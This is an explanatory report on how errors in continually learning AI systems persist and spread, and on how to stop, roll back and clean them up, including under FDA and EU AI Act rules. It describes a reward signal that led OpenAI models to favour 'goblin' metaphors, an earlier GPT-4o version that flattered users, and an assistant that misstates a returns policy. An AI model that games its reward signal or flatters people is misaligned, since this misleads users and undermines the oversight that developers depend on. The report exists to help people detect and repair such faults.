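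Errors can survive in other places too. An agent can recreate a deleted rule from old conversations in which it followed that rule. A reward model trained on the shop's ratings will still favour "30 days", and so may another team's model that learned from the same logs. A customer who was promised 30 days may bring an item back on day 20, or give a thumbs-down to the next assistant that correctly says 14. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o took about 24 hours, but it couldn't undo any decisions people had already made on the model's advice.

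### How goblins spread through OpenAI's models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless error that outlasted its source. Several of the company's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked its verbal tics and found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. |
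| By March 2026 | With GPT-5.4, users and staff noticed a bigger increase. OpenAI investigated again and found the link to ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. |
| Mid-March 2026 | OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. |
| By 29 April 2026 | Staff testing GPT-5.5 in Codex had noticed the habit again. OpenAI added an instruction against it and published its account. |

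Nerdy was a style users could select. Its instructions were to act as a playful, enthusiastic mentor, which partly explained the whimsy. OpenAI traced the rest of the habit in three steps.

OpenAI began by counting mentions of "goblin" separately for each ChatGPT personality. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so an average Nerdy response had about 80 times as many as an average response in the other styles. OpenAI would have expected a more even spread if the models had simply picked up an internet trend.

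OpenAI then used Codex to compare answers with and without creature words that the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher on average in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited. If the words had no effect on the score, this would have happened in about half of them. Comparing answers to the same task rules out the possibility that Nerdy users just asked more questions about fantasy games. The percentage doesn't show how much higher the scores were, and OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets.

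The last step was to find out why ordinary responses also mentioned goblins, since the model received this reward only when it had the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI tracked how often the model mentioned them with and without those instructions during training, and both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions doubled from 40 to 80 per 10,000 Nerdy answers, they might also double from 0.5 to 1 per 10,000 ordinary ones. This is good evidence that the habit transferred from one style to the others.

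Training the model on its own answers may have strengthened the habit further. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward favours a playful style, some of the rewarded answers mention goblins, and the model then mentions goblins more often. Some of its answers then become examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers. As in model collapse, the model learns from its own text, but here a reward had first made one habit more common.

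OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Both findings fit a feedback loop, but they don't show how much the reused answers contributed. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty reward may have affected it directly. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that a feedback loop spread the habit to other modes, but OpenAI's evidence doesn't establish this.

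Each of OpenAI's repairs dealt with a different part of the problem:

| Repair | What it did | What it couldn't fix |
|---|---|---|
| Retiring the Nerdy personality | Removed the style with the most mentions | The habit in ordinary responses |
| Removing the reward signal | Stopped training from rewarding creature words | Answers and weights that the signal had already shaped |
| Filtering creature words from training data | Made it harder for later models to learn the habit | GPT-5.5, which was already in training |
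| Adding an instruction to Codex | Discouraged GPT-5.5 from mentioning creatures | The tendency in the model's weights |

The Codex instruction, which The Decoder quotes, bans mentioning creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the lines about goblins, for users who want the goblins back. The command works only because the instruction hides the habit without removing it from the model.

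Filtering can miss bad examples or remove good ones. A filter for only "goblin" and "gremlin" would have missed the raccoons and pigeons, but removing every example that mentioned an animal would have discarded useful answers about frogs. OpenAI doesn't report how many good examples its filtering removed, or how often a model trained entirely after the repairs mentions goblins.

Mentions of goblins are unusually easy to trace because a program can count them without human judgment. Even so, OpenAI took about four months after its first measurement to retire Nerdy, partly because the early figures didn't look alarming. Flattery or a false returns policy could spread the same way but would be harder to find with a word search.

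### Stop rules and rollback paths

A stop rule specifies the measurement that triggers it, the action to take and who takes it. The retailer should write the rule before releasing an update, because a team that has just launched one has a strong incentive to wait for more data.

For example, staff could check 100 sale-return answers a day. If three or more were wrong, the engineer on duty would restore the old version within an hour. If one answer in 200 is normally wrong, this rule would cause a false alarm about once in ten weeks. If a fault raised the error rate to 10%, the rule would almost certainly trigger a rollback on the first full day.

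The retailer also needs a separate way to stop the assistant from learning. Pausing retraining and new memories for a day usually does little harm, so two wrong answers could be enough to trigger a pause. Chance alone would trigger one about once every eleven days. The pause keeps the problem from growing while staff decide whether a rollback is necessary. If no earlier version is safe, the assistant should show customers the written policy or pass their questions to staff.

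A rollback has to restore every part of the old version, including its weights, prompt, settings and memory. Combining old weights with a new prompt and a contaminated memory creates a version that nobody has tested. Even a fully restored version may fail if the tools it uses have changed since its release. Once a month, the retailer can move 1% of customers back to the old version for an hour to check that it still works and measure how long the switch takes.

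The previous version may already have the fault, as OpenAI found when it returned GPT-4o's users to a version that was already too flattering. To find a version without the fault, the retailer can write a test for it and run the test on the middle version in its archive. If that version passes, the fault began later. If it fails, the fault began with that version or an earlier one. Repeating this on the remaining half finds the first faulty version among 33, a week's output at Cursor's pace, in at most six tests. The method works only if the fault persists once it has appeared and the test detects it reliably.

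### Counting what a faulty version left behind

To find everything an error has affected, the retailer needs to record which version wrote each stored answer, which saved examples were in the prompt, and which training runs later used the answer.

In this invented case, the assistant starts with 1,000 correct answers in memory. It answers 200 questions a day about sale returns and saves all its answers overnight. For each question, it retrieves one saved answer at random as an example. A faulty version goes live on day 1. The retailer restores the old version after day 3 but leaves the memory unchanged. After day 7, the retailer retrains the assistant on that week's answers.

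An answer counts as affected if the faulty version generated it, if its prompt included an affected example, or if the model that generated it was trained on affected answers.

| Days | Version in use | Affected answers saved per day | Total affected by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Faulty | 200 | 600 |
| 4 to 7 | Restored | 75 | 900 |
| 8 to 10 | Retrained | 200 | 1,500 |

At the end of day 3, 600 of the 1,600 saved answers (37.5%) are affected. Each day, the restored version therefore retrieves an affected example for about 75 of its 200 questions and saves about 75 more affected answers. The affected share of the memory stays at 37.5% however long this version runs. Retraining makes things worse, because every answer from the new version is affected.

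After ten days, 1,500 of the 3,000 stored answers are affected. If the retailer searches only for answers written by the faulty version, it will find 600 of them. If it also traces which answers were retrieved as examples for later ones, it will find 1,125. It can find the other 375 only if it recorded which answers went into the retraining.

Most assistants retrieve several examples per question, which spreads the effect much faster. With four random examples, the restored version would retrieve at least one affected example for 85% of questions on day 4, and almost every new answer would soon count as affected. It may then be simpler to restore a copy of the whole memory from before day 1 and add back the later answers that pass a check.

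### Cleaning up

"Affected" doesn't mean "wrong". If a fifth of the 1,500 affected answers are wrong, deleting all of them would discard 1,200 good ones. The retailer could instead proceed like this:

1. Stop all retraining and new memories, then restore the version from before day 1. The version retrained after day 7 has to go too, even if its test scores look normal.
2. Quarantine the 1,500 answers by moving them to a place that neither the assistant nor any training run can read. Staff will still need them to investigate the fault and find the customers who got wrong answers.
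3. Check the quarantined answers against the written returns policy and put the correct ones back. Customer ratings would be a poor check, because they helped to cause the original refund error. Where checking isn't practical, leave the answers in quarantine.
4. Warn any team whose models used the affected data. They need to trace their own copies, since quarantining the originals doesn't change a model that has already learned from them.
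5. Retrain from the restored weights on the 1,000 original answers, the 500 unaffected new ones and any that passed the check.
6. Write a regression test for the failure, with the sale-return question in several wordings. The faulty version should fail it and the restored version should pass. Add the test to the permanent regression set and the canary tasks.
7. Contact the 300 customers who got a wrong answer, and decide whether to honour what the assistant promised.

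Starting from the restored weights matters because the retailer can't delete individual lessons from the retrained ones. Further training on correct answers might make the error rare in tests without removing it completely. It is therefore safest to keep a copy of the weights from before each retraining, although the copies take up storage and repeating the training takes time.

Removing data can also distort what remains, as it did in the hospital simulations by Vaid and colleagues. The retailer should check whether the quarantine has removed most examples of any one kind of question, and ask staff to write replacements if it has.

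Little published evidence shows how completely a clean-up like this works. OpenAI's goblin account covers several of the steps but doesn't measure their combined effect on a later model.

### Change plans for medical devices

In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device generally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. That would be slow for software that learns from new data. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review certain changes in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out its three parts:

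- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer plans to make, how often it expects to make them, and whether they will be automatic.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It also sets the results that a change must achieve.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

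The FDA's 2025 edition keeps these three parts. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), a manufacturer can skip a new application only if it makes the change exactly as the plan prescribes.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that warns hospital staff when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms without missing many more emergencies. The plan sets the largest acceptable loss of sensitivity, measured against the original device. If the retrained model stays within that limit and reduces false alarms as planned, the manufacturer can release it. But if the model can also predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer can't advertise this without a new application, because the plan didn't cover it.

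The guidance includes several of the safeguards described above. Manufacturers should compare each new version with both the original device, which serves as a frozen baseline, and the latest one. If a change fails its test for reasons they can't resolve, they should record the failure and not release the change. The FDA also suggests that they consider how to trace problems in their data, when to remove obsolete data, and whether to set criteria for a rollback. Another question is whether to rerun old patient data through an updated model and tell patients if the results differ in a way that matters. This would help find people whom an earlier version misjudged.

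None of the FDA's example questions is directly about whether a device's own predictions have shaped the data used to retrain it. The closest is whether errors in the reference standard, which defines the right answer for each patient, are correlated with the device's errors. In the simulations where false alarms came true, the two sets of errors would be correlated, because patients' charts recorded the model's mistakes as correct predictions.

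A strict plan can also complicate a clean-up. In another FDA example, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings but has to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. The manufacturer needs a new application, even though its plan included the change. A manufacturer that discovers its labels are corrupt may also need one if its plan doesn't allow for better labels.

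The guidance is not legally binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. If a manufacturer departs from the plan, the device generally counts as adulterated and misbranded under US law, and the FDA can seize it or ask a court to stop its sale.

### Feedback loops in the EU AI Act

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, explicitly covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must prevent, or at least minimise, the risk that "possibly biased outputs" affect the data the system later works from, and take appropriate measures against any loops that remain. The paragraph also says that backup or fail-safe plans, which could include a tested rollback, may help make a system robust.

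The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* gives the example of a hiring system that is biased against a group of applicants. If the developer retrains the system on decisions it has made, the bias can grow.

Article 15(4) doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The law firm Cooley reports that the Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026. The new dates are:

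| High-risk systems | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, and their safety components | 2 August 2028 |

Systems on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. It isn't obvious when an adaptive AI system's small updates add up to a significant change in design. A hiring system released in 2027 might retrain every week for years without any update being significant on its own.

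The EU's AI Act has a rule that resembles the FDA's plans. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a change can be a "substantial modification" only if the developer did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment. This gives developers a reason to describe in advance how a system will keep learning. The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit the requirements in Article 15 for some regulated products if other EU laws protect people at least as well.

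It is also unclear what "biased" means in Article 15(4). The refund assistant's false answer doesn't discriminate against anyone, so a narrow reading might not cover an error like it, even in a high-risk system. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes feedback loops more broadly, as one way a model's outputs can change the data it later receives. The Commission has to publish guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, which could clarify this. The refund assistant itself probably isn't high-risk, so Article 15(4) wouldn't apply to it on either reading.

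Neither the FDA's guidance nor Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act sets an error rate at which a developer must stop a system, or specifies how far to trace the answers that a faulty version influenced. The FDA asks manufacturers to propose their own criteria, while the Act requires "appropriate" measures. Neither specifies whether a developer may keep weights trained on contaminated data if the model now passes its tests. A developer could meet a plan's performance targets while the original error remained in its archive, where it could contaminate the next retraining.
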